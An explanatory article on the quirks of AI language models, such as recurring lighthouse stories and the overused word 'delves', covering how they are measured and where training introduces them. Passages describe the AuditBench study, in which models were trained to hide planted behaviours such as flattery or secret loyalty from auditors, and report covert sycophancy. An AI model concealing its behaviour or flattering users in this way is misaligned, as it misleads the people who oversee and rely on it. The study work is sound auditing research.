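# How the quirks of AI language models spread through their users

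## What a model quirk is, and why the number of users matters

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to a request. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. When a request gives little detail, such as "Write a story", the models' stories are often alike. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) sent five requests of this sort a thousand times each to four models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI. Of the 20,000 stories, 51.2% had a lighthouse in them and 26.5% had a character called Elias. The name appeared 2,428 times per million words in the models' stories, compared with 2.7 times per million in a collection of 2,700 contemporary English novels.

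The prompt "Write a story" does not require a lighthouse, and presumably nobody at the four organisations wanted one. A habit like this is a quirk, meaning a stable preference of a model that its task does not require and its developer did not intend. "Preference" here means that some outputs come up more often than others that would have worked equally well, and does not imply feelings. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in the same descriptive way for the choices of 20 models, and takes no position on whether models experience anything.

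A stable preference is one that holds across most ordinary phrasings of a question. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 42 models five wordings of each of 30 requests and found the answers fairly consistent across wordings. But phrasing can still affect a preference. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked models to pick between two numbers, two first names or two invented cities, using 50 near-identical phrasings. Every preference they examined grew stronger or weaker with the phrasing. When asked which item they would "put first", the models overwhelmingly chose the name that comes first in the alphabet.

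### Errors, intended character and shared tastes

When users ask what to name their child, a model may lean towards names beginning with a vowel. No single reply is a mistake, because the question has no right answer, unlike a question about when Netflix was founded. Blumer and colleagues explicitly do not count such leanings as errors of reasoning. This is part of why developers miss quirks. A bug tends to show up as a falling test score or a jump in some training measurement, as OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) points out, but a verbal habit can develop without affecting either.

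Developers also give their models a character on purpose, and that is not a quirk. OpenAI meant the "Nerdy" personality it once offered in ChatGPT to be playful, but the frequent goblins in its metaphors were unintended.

It would be odd to call a preference a quirk if most people share it. The 20 models that Wang and colleagues tested favoured well-written questions and avoided obscene ones. Plenty of people would probably do the same, but the study did not give people the same choices.

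Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, come closer to separating what models share from what is peculiar to each. They had ten models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how pleasant, how concrete or how masculine or feminine a word is, and collected 74.9 million ratings. They then treated each rating as the sum of an overall average, what all the models agree on about that word, the model's general tendency to rate high or low, the model's own deviation on that particular word, and random noise. On average, agreement about words accounted for 32.1% of the variation, and the models' own deviations on particular words accounted for 16.9%. The share from these deviations ranged from 4.8% for pleasantness to 34.0% for gender association.

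Quirks include more than the 16.9%, because models can agree with one another and still differ from people. The models' ratings correlated only moderately with human ones, with averages between 0.48 and 0.67, where 1 is a perfect match. Elias is another example, since all four story-writing models share him and human novelists do not.

Arbitrary preferences are harder to distinguish from justified ones. When Blumer and colleagues had models choose between two first names, the models chose 65 to 75% of the time, depending on the model, the name that was more popular among babies born in 2020, and they tended to reject names typical of 1960. That preference looks like sensible advice for parents naming a baby now, but it is a distortion for a novelist naming a character in her sixties. The models were asked only which name they preferred, so the data don't show whether the preference is arbitrary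 or justified.

A more serious case is that models avoid awkward questions. Wang and colleagues let 20 models choose which of two questions to answer, and all of them tended to avoid questions where an honest reply would be unwelcome to the person asking. The pooled effect implies that a model would pick such a question over an otherwise comparable one about one time in seven. The researchers call this covert sycophancy and suspect that training on human approval produced it. Others might call it tact, and a company might defend it as caution.

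*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) gives two reasons why such disputes persist. People disagree about which differences between texts are meaningful, and AI companies deliberately narrow their models' behaviour to make it safe, which also changes behaviour they didn't mean to affect. The same training can therefore produce both wanted and unwanted uniformity. Outsiders can often judge whether a task required a preference, but they usually have to guess whether the developer intended it. A preference can be a quirk whether or not it is harmful. OpenAI, for example, describes its goblins as delightful or annoying depending on whom one asks.

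### Style, taste and values

Stylistic quirks are about how a model writes, such as its favourite words, stock phrases and ways of laying out an answer. They include the goblin metaphors and much less conspicuous habits, which together are enough to identify a model. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a program to tell which of five chatbots had written a text. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The clues were mainly in word choice, but they remained when another model rewrote, translated or summarized the text, so some of the pattern must be in the content as well as the phrasing.

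An aesthetic quirk is a model's preference in matters where no answer is correct. Elias and the lighthouse are examples. The five models in *Bouba Beats Kiki* chose between pairs of numbers from 0 to 999 without being told what the numbers were for, and they picked the larger one in 70 to 79% of pairs. When they chose between two first names, they picked the one starting with a vowel in 60 to 76% of pairs.

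Normative quirks concern what is right, or how people ought to live. USC Dornsife's *AI is changing more than your writing* describes a review of earlier research, led by the social psychologist Yalda Daryani, which found that models tend to favour individual freedom and fairness over tradition, authority and community. Readers who share those priorities will probably take a model's advice as neutral, while readers from a place where community comes first will notice that it favours other values. Normative quirks are the hardest kind to classify as intended or unintended, because a company may well want its model to favour fairness without having considered which values would get less weight as a result.

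### How developers train a model

Training begins with pretraining, for which the developer gathers a very large collection of text. Hamilton and Mimno put the collection at about 3.89 billion documents for OLMo 3, whose training data the Allen Institute for AI has made public. The developer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. An automatic procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next a little more probable, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has no particular tendency to be helpful. Given a question, it may continue with more questions.

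Instruction tuning turns the pretrained model into something people can use. The developer supplies example requests with good answers, and the model learns to produce similar answers. In preference training, which comes next, the model produces answers, people or a scoring model judge them, and the training makes the better-liked kind of answer more probable. The score an answer receives during training is the reward signal. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) notes that next-token prediction remains the main driver of a model's behaviour even after these stages, so habits from pretraining can persist.

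For some tasks the reward signal can be objective, because a computer can run code against tests or check a mathematical proof line by line. No such check exists for a baby's name or the opening of a story, so the signal has to come from somebody's taste or from a model that stands in for it.

The stages after pretraining also use far less material. Hamilton and Mimno counted 68,674 stories in OLMo 3's instruction tuning, 6,876 in its preference training, and 3,408 in a final stage of reinforcement learning, where the model practises and receives scores. The pretraining collection had 33 million documents marked as literature. A few thousand examples can therefore influence every story the finished model writes.

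A base model can imitate almost any author. The later stages of training, among other things, give it a default character. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) view this default as a helpful assistant, and argue that the preferences a model displays depend on the persona it is using. Most users never ask for a different persona, so they encounter the assistant's quirks.

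### How a model draws an answer

Even after all this training, a model does not hold one fixed answer to each request. It still produces probabilities for the next token. In ordinary use the software draws one token at random, with likelier tokens drawn more often, adds it to the text, and asks the model for a fresh set of probabilities. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities along the way:

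P(answer | request) = P(token 1 | request) × P(token 2 | request, token 1) × …

Rios-Sialer pictures the result as a tree. Each token opens a branch, and everything that follows depends on the branch taken. Once "lighthouse" appears in a story, "keeper" becomes a likely continuation, and a small early bias can shape the whole plot. The same request sent twice will usually produce two different texts from the same tree.

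A quirk is a tilt in these probabilities. Elias is a large one that anyone who asks for a dozen stories can see, but many are much smaller. Suppose a phrase would suit one answer in 2,000, but a model uses it in one in 1,000. Someone who reads 100 of the model's answers has about a 90% chance of never seeing the phrase. With a model that had no tilt, the chance would be 95%, too close for a reader to tell the two models apart. In 100,000 answers, the phrase should appear about 100 times instead of 50. Chance would move the count by ten or so in either direction, so the excess would be clear.

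### What a billion users add

Few people will ever look at 100,000 answers from one model, but its users together receive that many very quickly. OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), up from 900 million in late February, according to CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*. Google's Gemini app has passed 1 billion monthly users, 350 million more than a year earlier, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. Weekly and monthly counts are not directly comparable, and many people use both products, so the two totals cannot be added.

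The reach of a slight quirk is then a matter of multiplication. Take the phrase that appears in one answer per thousand, and assume, very conservatively, that each of OpenAI's users receives one answer a week:

1,200,000,000 users × 1 answer per week × 1/1,000 = 1,200,000 appearances per week

At that rate, the phrase appears more than 62 million times a year. But if each user gets one answer a week, about 95% of them would never see it during that year.

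This calculation is simplified because it treats OpenAI's several models as one, with a single rate for the phrase, and doesn't account for users often asking for many answers in a day. It also leaves out the requests that other companies' software sends directly to a model. For Google's models, that traffic had reached nearly 32 billion tokens a minute by October 2026, according to Rijo.

A human writer can have the same habit with little effect. A columnist who files 250 pieces a year and uses a pet phrase in one piece per thousand will print it about once every four years. Other columnists have different pet phrases, so no single one stands out across a newspaper's staff. But the users of one model all draw from the same set of probabilities, so the text they get is biased in the same way.

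Because a model's quirks reach many users, they could cause homogenization, a fall in the variety of what many people write, say or choose. Sourati and colleagues fear such a fall in language, perspective and styles of reasoning. Multiplying a quirk's frequency by the number of users shows how often it reaches a screen, but not whether homogenization happens, because users may delete a phrase, ignore a suggested name or disagree with advice.

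The remaining questions are where quirks come from, how they affect people's output and choices, and what developers and users can do about them. Answering any of these questions requires a way to detect a tilt that a single response doesn't reveal.

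## How quirks are found and measured

Finding a quirk requires counting how often something occurs across many answers and comparing that count with something else. The name Elias looked odd in the models' stories only because human novelists rarely use it. The methods below differ mainly in what they count and what they compare it with.

### Excess words

When epidemiologists estimate the toll of a pandemic, they compare the year's deaths with the number that earlier years would lead them to expect. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, applied the same idea to words. They took 15.1 million English abstracts published between 2010 and 2024 from PubMed, a database of medical literature, and worked out what share of each year's abstracts contained each word. The observed share in 2024 is p.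 The expected share, q, continues the trend from 2021 to 2022:

q = p(2022) + 2 × max(p(2022) − p(2021), 0)

If a word was already becoming more common, the formula extends the rise for two more years. If the word was in decline, q stays at the 2022 level. The researchers skipped 2023 because ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and could already have affected it. They then measured the excess in two ways:

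r = p / q  and  δ = p − q

The ratio r picks out rare words well, and the gap δ is better for common ones. A word that rises from 1 in 1,000 abstracts to 10 in 1,000 has a ratio of 10 but a gap of only 0.009. A word that rises from 50% of abstracts to 60% has a ratio of just 1.2 and a gap of 0.1. In 2024, the ratio was 28.0 for "delves" and 13.8 for "underscores", while "potential" had a gap of 0.052.

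Vocabulary also changes for reasons unrelated to AI, so Kobak and colleagues repeated the calculation for every year from 2013. Because of an epidemic, "Zika" reached a ratio of 40.4 in 2017, higher than "delves" in 2024. But the excess words of earlier years were mostly about subject matter, like "respiratory" during the COVID pandemic. Of the 454 excess words in 2024, 379 were style words, such as "showcasing", and two thirds of those were verbs. An epidemic or medical discovery is unlikely to explain the rise in these style words.

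The gap also gives an estimate of how many abstracts went through a model. If models caused "potential" to appear in 5.2 percentage points more abstracts than expected, then they processed at least 5.2% of abstracts. Kobak and colleagues got a higher figure by counting abstracts that contained at least one word from a list. A list of 291 rarer style words gave 13.6%, and a separate list of ten common ones, such as "crucial" and "insights", gave 13.4%, for an average of 13.5%. For computational papers from China, the figure was 41%.

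The 13.5% estimate is a lower bound because a model can process an abstract without adding any of these words, and authors can delete the ones it adds. Native English speakers may be better at noticing them, so the low figure for the United Kingdom, about 5%, might partly reflect more careful editing.

The estimate holds only if models caused the rise. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) reports that the use of "mash" in biomedical abstracts increased tenfold, though ChatGPT isn't known to overuse the word. The likely reason is that liver specialists renamed a common disease MASH in 2023. To screen out such cases, the researchers had ChatGPT write 9,953 abstracts to match human ones. They kept a word only if its rise had no obvious explanation and ChatGPT used it significantly more than the human authors did.

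That check doesn't help if people have started to use the words that models overuse in their own writing. Excess vocabulary reflects both this adoption and direct use of a model, as *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) points out. Kobak and colleagues expect adoption to be a much smaller and slower effect, but they can't separate the two. If they are wrong about its size, 13.5% is not a lower bound on direct use.

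### Pairwise similarity

Some habits concern a whole text, such as its plot or line of argument, and no single word gives them away. To compare whole texts, researchers usually have software turn each one into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and around 0 when they have nothing in common. The pairwise similarity of n texts is the average over all pairs:

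S = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ cos(vᵢ, vⱼ), summed over all pairs with i < j

Three stories make three pairs. If the cosines of those pairs are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, the pairwise similarity is their average, 0.4. One weakness of this measure is that the average doesn't show that two of the stories are nearly copies of each other.

A similarity score between two chatbots' answers means little by itself, since any two answers to the same request will share a topic. Sun and colleagues therefore also compared repeated answers from the same chatbot, and found that these were considerably more alike on average than answers from different chatbots. On ROUGE-1, which measures how many words two texts have in common, answers to the same prompt averaged 0.499 between different chatbots and 0.660 within the same chatbot. On BERTScore, which compares vectors instead of exact words, the averages were 0.220 and 0.482.

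The vectors also mix everything in a text together. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) changed how models chose characters' names, and the measured similarity between stories fell slightly for most models. They warn that this doesn't show the plots had become more varied. *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (2026) notes that automated scores may also miss differences that human readers would notice.

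### Collision probability

Names are easier to handle than plots, because two names are either the same or not. Mozo Quesada and colleagues measure how concentrated they are with what they call the Slop Ratio:

SR = Σ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / (N(N − 1))

The formula gives a collision probability, the chance that two named characters drawn at random from a set of stories share a name. N is the number of named characters in the stories, and cᵢ is the number with name i. The first character drawn has name i with probability cᵢ/N. If it does, cᵢ − 1 of the remaining N − 1 characters have the same name, so the chance of drawing name i twice is cᵢ/N × (cᵢ − 1)/(N − 1). The formula adds this up over all names, and a name that occurs only once adds zero.

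Suppose that 22 of 100 characters are called Elara and the other 78 all have different names:

SR = (22 × 21) / (100 × 99) = 462 / 9,900 ≈ 0.047

About one pair in 21 would match. The models' ordinary stories were worse than this, with an average of 0.073.

The ratio doesn't require a list of suspicious names in advance, which is useful because models favour different names in different languages. It can also be split into one part for "known" names and another for "emergent" ones. Mozo Quesada and colleagues count a name as known if at least 2% of the characters in a model's ordinary output have it, and as emergent otherwise. The two parts add up to the total, so a researcher who bans the name Elara can see whether another name has replaced it.

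However, very different sets of names can have the same ratio. Eleven names used seven times each, plus 23 names used once, also give 462/9,900. That set has 34 different names, while the set with 22 Elaras has 79. Someone reading the stories in a row would probably find the two sets monotonous in different ways. The ratio also depends on what counts as the same name. Kaelen Voss and Kaelen Thorne match if only first names are compared, but not if full names are. The ratio also needs plenty of characters. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the 20 models, used proper names in only 12% of its stories, which left about 30 characters to count, so the researchers excluded it from their averages.

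### Guessing which model wrote a text

A researcher can also train a program to guess the author of a text without telling it what to look for. If it guesses better than chance, the authors must differ in some way. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise five chatbots, using 10,000 answers from each, and tested it on 1,000 others.

The researchers damaged the texts in various ways and trained new classifiers on the damaged versions to find out which features distinguished the chatbots. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

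| What the classifier saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original text | 97.1% |
| No punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, with the words blanked out | 73.1% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |

Most of the signal is therefore in the vocabulary. A much simpler program, using only the frequencies of words and two-word phrases, still reached 85.5% accuracy. It relied on ordinary phrases, like ChatGPT's "certainly", "such as" and "overall", and Claude's "according to" and "based on". Claude also used "the", "and" and "of" less than the others did. The first token of an answer was enough for about 50% accuracy. Accuracy was still 91.8% when another model translated the answers into Chinese, and 58.1% when it instead summarised each one in a paragraph.

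Sun and colleagues also checked whether a classifier would find differences where there should be hardly any. They generated answers from one model using different methods of sampling tokens, and trained classifiers to tell the methods apart. With two methods, the highest accuracy was 59.6%, compared with 50% for guessing.

A classifier can be highly accurate even if no single quirk is strong, because it can add up hundreds of differences that no reader would notice. It also detects only differences between models, so if every model often uses the name Elias, the name doesn't help to tell them apart. The particular phrases are probably out of date, because the chatbots in the study were from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and developers do fix habits that people complain about. GPT-5.4, for instance, uses far fewer em dashes than its predecessors.

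### Habits of storytelling

Plot habits may last longer, because a writer or developer can't remove them with a quick edit. In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) looked for them in 61,608 stories. They began with 10,272 published short stories by human authors, had a model infer a writing prompt from each one, and had five other models write stories from the prompts. The stories averaged 4,753 words, much longer than the texts in most such studies.

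The researchers used GPT-5.1 to find habits to measure instead of choosing them in advance. The model wrote structured summaries of 600 stories, covering elements such as plot, characters and setting. It then compared the versions written to the same prompt and proposed multiple-choice questions that would distinguish them, such as how often the story jumps in time. After removing duplicates, the researchers had Gemini 3 Flash answer the remaining 304 questions for every story.

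A classifier that didn't use the 47 questions about style separated human from AI stories with a macro-F1 score of 93.2%. This measure penalises both missed cases and false alarms and gives each category equal weight. The classifier scored 68.4% at identifying a story's source as human or one of the five models, compared with 16.7% for guessing. Classifiers that used the raw text scored over 99% on both tasks, but a list of plot habits is easier to interpret. The narrator explained the theme in 77% of AI stories, compared with 52% of human ones. AI stories also more often had no subplots (79% against 57%) and more often conveyed emotion mostly through bodily sensations (81% against 38%).

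Each model except Kimi K2.5 also had clear habits of its own. GPT-5.4 used gossip to move the plot in 64% of its stories, while the other models and the human authors did so in 44% to 55% of theirs. When Russell and colleagues had Gemini rewrite the clichés and purple prose in 278 of its own stories, the score for detecting those stories fell only from 95.5% to 93.9%. So these habits largely don't depend on wording.

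Language models both proposed the questions and answered them, and a model may be a poor judge of habits it shares. People checked 240 of the answers and mostly agreed with Gemini (a kappa of 0.84, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). A detailed prompt may also dictate some features of a story, so that models look alike because they followed the same instructions. *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence* addresses both concerns by comparing StoryScope's answers with the author's own coding and working out which features each prompt bears on. The human stories came from published anthologies, so they set a higher standard than most people who ask a chatbot for a story would reach by themselves.

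### Separating a quirk from a general tendency

Kriegmair and Wulff have a different objection to classifiers. A classifier can recognise a model by its formatting and stock phrases without showing that the model judges anything differently. Personality questionnaires have a similar problem, because a model that gives high scores to everything will look like an enthusiast. To get around this, they had each of their ten models rate every word five times on each scale. The models were open-weight ones, which anyone can download. For each scale, the researchers fitted this equation:

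yᵢⱼₖ = μ + τᵢ + βⱼ + ιᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼₖ

Here y is the rating that model j gives word i on its k-th try. The terms on the right are the overall average μ, the shared judgment of the word τᵢ, the model's general bias βⱼ, its idiosyncrasy for that word ιᵢⱼ, and the noise ε, which changes from one try to the next.

Suppose models rate words on a scale from 1 (very feminine) to 7 (very masculine), and the overall average is 4.0. The average for "ledger" is 4.5, and one model tends to rate every word 0.3 too low. Its expected rating for "ledger" is then about 4.2. If its five ratings of the word average 5.4, the difference of 1.2 is roughly its idiosyncrasy for that word, and the scatter of the five ratings around 5.4 is noise. With only one rating per word, it would be impossible to separate the idiosyncrasy from the noise.

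Idiosyncrasy accounted for 16.9% of the variance and shared judgment for 32.1%, which leaves about half for bias and noise. The proportions varied a lot between scales. On morality, for example, much of the disagreement came from some models rating everything higher than others did, so a simple average would have made them look as if they had different moral outlooks.

To check whether their analysis could find idiosyncrasy where there was none, Kriegmair and Wulff ran it on 100 artificial sets of ratings for each scale, all generated without idiosyncrasy. It never attributed more than 0.033% of the variance to idiosyncrasy. They also tested whether a model's deviations are related across scales by using its deviations on 13 scales to predict those on the fourteenth. Depending on the model, its own deviations explained 1.74 to 3.43 times as much of the variance as other models' deviations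 did.

This is good evidence that the differences are real and stable, at least for single words without context. Their effects on behaviour remain untested. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether a model that rates "ledger" as masculine writes about more male accountants, and whether the deviations persist when words appear in context.

### Comparing two models to find unlisted quirks

Researchers can count a quirk, such as frequent mentions of lighthouses, only after someone has thought to look for it. To find quirks that nobody has thought of, they can give two models the same prompts and have a third model describe how the answers differ. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) does this with 1,000 prompts that real users had sent to chatbots. The third model notes the differences for each prompt, software groups similar notes, and a model sums up each group as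 a hypothesis, such as that model A gives more warnings. The method then attributes the trait to whichever model shows it in most of the group's notes.

Another method uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as legal language or an apology. Researchers run both sets of answers through the same "reader" model and look for features that are active much more often for one set than for the other. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares this method with one in which a language model looks for properties found in one model's answer but in none of several other models' answers. Comparing one model with several others is closer to what is needed to find a quirk peculiar to a single model.

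*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares the internal activity of two models and looks for features that only one of them has. The aim is to uncover "unknown unknowns" in new models, but the paper treats the results as leads that other methods have to confirm.

Like classifiers, these comparisons miss quirks that both models share. For example, a comparison of two of Hamilton and Mimno's four models could easily miss the lighthouses. Comparing a model with human writers, or with its own base model, would be more likely to reveal them.

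### Searching the training signal

Developers can also look for quirks before a model learns them. In preference training, a reward model often stands in for human judges, and any feature it favours for no good reason can become a habit. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models and language models used as judges for biases the researchers already suspected, and found that they preferred structured answers 89.5% of the time and wordy ones 60.1% of the time. *UNMASK* (2026) instead searches for any simple feature that predicts which of two answers people preferred. It recovered the known biases towards certain lengths and formats without instructions to look for them. But in one set of comparisons, none of 95 candidate features was significant. The search can't show whether that set was free of such biases or had biases that the features couldn't express.

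A feature can predict a preference without causing it. Longer answers, for example, may win because they contain more information. *RewardExplainer* (2026) tested suspected causes by changing the answers, and identified six potential biases. The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite losing answers to add one of the suspect features without changing the substance, and retrained the reward models on the results. On two tests of bias, the retrained models did better than models retrained on the same amount of ordinary preference data, which suggests that the biases were real.

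Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, went a step further and tried to predict what a model would learn from a set of preference data. They used Dolci, a public dataset from the team behind OLMo, in which each prompt comes with a chosen and a rejected answer. With a sparse autoencoder they recorded which features were active in each answer. A feature scores +1 for a pair if it is present only in the chosen answer, −1 if it is present only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. The researchers averaged these scores over groups of related features and compared different parts of the dataset:

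Δ = average score inside a group of examples − average score in the rest of the data

If features for compliance average +0.3 among dangerous requests and +0.1 in the rest of the data, then the difference, Δ, is 0.2, and the data may be training the model to comply with dangerous requests. Subtracting the second average matters because chosen answers tend to be longer, and longer answers activate more features of every kind.

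A search through so many combinations will turn up some patterns by luck. Bhalla and colleagues kept only those that pointed the same way in both halves of the data, but a chance pattern would pass that check about half the time. As a stronger test, they trained a model on the data and compared the actual changes with their predictions. The predictions for groups of features accounted for about 90% of the variation in the changes (R² = 0.9). A second version of the method, which predicts changes for particular kinds of prompt, was less accurate (R² = 0.58), partly because some of these prompts made up only about 0.1% of the data.

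Some of the predictions that came true were strange. After preference training, the model complied with more harmful requests, flattered people who asked about speculative physics, and invented more web links when the topic was sensitive. The physics habit would be hard to anticipate, and a general test of flattery would probably not detect it.

### Tests with planted quirks

Nobody knows how many real quirks a search has missed, so researchers plant some in a model and see how many an investigator can find. Quirks like these are easy to plant. In an experiment on suppressing unwanted traits, Bhalla and colleagues changed the training examples for 5% of prompts to include goblins, and the resulting model mentioned goblins in half of its answers on a set of test tasks.

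*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the largest published test of detection. The researchers made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, self-promotion or secret loyalty to a country, and trained the models not to admit to it. A program built on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The run counted as a success if any guess was right.

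The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best additional tool, which raised this to 58.0%, used a helper model to write the beginnings of many texts. The model under investigation then continued them as plain text, outside its role as an assistant. Tools that inspect a model's internal activity did less well, and sparse autoencoders provided little benefit. Some behaviours were much easier to find than others. The investigator identified a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs using ordinary conversation, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17.

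How the behaviour was planted also made a large difference. With the best tool, the success rate reached 86.6% for some of the models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but the tool helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations. Real quirks probably resemble these harder cases, because a model usually picks up a habit from examples and not from a description of itself. But they are not deliberately concealed, which should make them easier to find.

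An investigator may miss a quirk because the model doesn't clearly show it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models and found that only seven clearly showed the behaviour they were supposed to have. To pass, a model had to show it in more than half of its answers to prompts designed to bring it out, and far more often than an unmodified model did.

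AuditBench can't measure how often an auditor reports a quirk in a model that has none, because all 56 of its models have a quirk to find. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026) gives some idea of the risk. The researchers questioned an ordinary Llama model with no planted quirk, using a prompt that pressed it to name a hidden goal. In 9% of its answers, the model described encouraging users to become emotionally attached, which matches one of AuditBench's behaviours, and in 6.5% it described promoting itself.

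## Where quirks enter during training

Researchers disagree about where quirks come from. Some think a base model acquires its preferences in pretraining and later stages only bring them out. Others think instruction tuning or preference training creates them. If a habit comes from a few thousand example stories, developers should be able to remove it by replacing the stories, but a habit from pretraining might return whatever examples they use.

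The best-documented case is the lighthouse story. OLMo 3, one of the four models that wrote it, has public training data, so researchers can count the story's words at every stage of training.

### The lighthouse in the training data

Hamilton and Mimno looked for what their 20,000 stories had in common by using a small model to extract the characters' first names, the settings and the professions. They then used a statistical method to narrow the most common of these to 11 words: Elias, Mara, Elara, lighthouse, keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor. At least one of them appeared in 88.3% of the stories. Two thirds of the stories had any combination of "Elias", "lighthouse" and "keeper", and 26.5% had an Elias. Gizmodo's *Why Do Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Someone Named 'Elias Thorne'?* mistakenly gave the two-thirds figure as the share with Elias the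 lighthouse keeper.

All four models used the lighthouse setting, but they mostly differed in the names they chose. Gemini used "Elias" 10,752 times per million words, and Claude only 9 times. GPT used "Mara" most, and OLMo used "Elara" most. Mentions of the lighthouse ranged from 1,328 per million words for GPT to 9,012 for Claude, which titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

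Human fiction doesn't explain either. Of 272,600 amateur stories from a Reddit writing forum, 235 mention a lighthouse, which is less than 0.1%. OLMo's training data doesn't come close to the model's own rates, as these counts per million words show:

| Word | Published novels | Fiction in pretraining data | Fiction in later training data | OLMo's own stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 6,626 |
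| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 893 |
| Mara | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 | 85 |
| lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 1,959 |

OLMo's order of preference among the names is Elara, Elias, Mara. The order is the same in the later training data and reversed in the pretraining data. This suggests that the preference came from later training, though three names could match by chance. The lighthouse is harder to explain, because it is only about twice as common in the later data as in the pretraining data, and OLMo uses it nearly 200 times as often as even the later data would suggest.

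Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in OLMo's later training data contain any of the 11 words. The share rises from 3.0% in instruction tuning to 8.0% in preference training and 10.9% in reinforcement learning. This rise does not prove that the reward stages are responsible, because about two thirds of the 3,053 stories are in the much larger instruction-tuning data. Hamilton and Mimno also counted only the preferred answer where the data paired it with a rejected one. If the rejected stories contained the words just as often, preference training would not have taught the model to favour those words.

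### Inheritance from an older chatbot

Models may pick up the story from each other. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) published the logs of a million conversations between users and ChatGPT. Other developers have since trained models on them, and about three quarters of the stories in OLMo's later training come from WildChat or datasets derived from it. Hamilton told the reporter Samantha Cole (2026), in *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'*, that 166 of the million conversations contain the name Elias, in the familiar lighthouse style. According to Hamilton, models trained on WildChat copied the style, and developers then used those models to write training data for newer ones.

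This could explain how the story spread, but not why an early ChatGPT model first wrote it. A name that occurs in one conversation in 6,000 would also need something to amplify it at each step. If every model had learned the story from the same source, one might expect them to use the same name for the keeper, but they don't. In *Meet Elias Thorne, top 50 oncology author*, the software engineer Daniel May gave the same request to eight models from different companies. Four wrote about a lighthouse keeper, but only two of those called him Elias. The names may have changed over time within each family of models, but nobody outside the companies can check this because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish their training data.

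Hamilton and Mimno have another guess, which they left for future work to test. Many of the stories in OLMo's later training are fan fiction about cartoons, video games and Japanese media, and some contain adult content or toilet humour. Training that steers a model away from copyrighted characters and sexual material would increase the share of harmless stories, such as those about lighthouse keepers. This probably contributes, but it can't be the whole explanation. To raise the share of stories with any of the 11 words from 3.9% to 88% by exclusion alone, the training would have to rule out more than 99% of the stories without them, and plenty of those are presumably harmless too.

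### Elias Thorne, author

The name Elias also appears on published books, now with a surname. On Amazon, May found "Elias Thorne" listed as the author of a handbook of alternative cancer treatments, a guide to YouTube's algorithm, a book on Greek mythology and a psychological thriller. The cancer handbook ranked 18th in oncology nursing but about 2.7 millionth among all books, so it can't have sold many copies, though bad advice about cancer is a concern even with few readers. Cole found the name used for heroes of fantasy novels, on albums of birdsong and in made-up news, including a report that the richest man in Ohio had died with twelve dollars in his pocket.

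Nobody has shown that a chatbot chose the name in each of these cases. Real people could be called Elias Thorne, and a publisher could pick the name after seeing it elsewhere. But Google searches for the name were flat from 2015 until late 2025 and peaked in early 2026, and it's hard to imagine one person writing all those books. Most likely, several people asked a model for a book or an author and kept the name it gave them.

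### Evidence that the preferences are already there

A model has to get its first lighthouse from somewhere, and the most direct case for pretraining comes from Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*. They took 100 open-ended requests from the *Artificial Hivemind* collection and sampled 50 answers to each from OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, a family of models built on Meta's Llama 3.1. They did this after every stage of later training. The average pairwise similarity of the answers was already high after instruction tuning:

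| Model | After instruction tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
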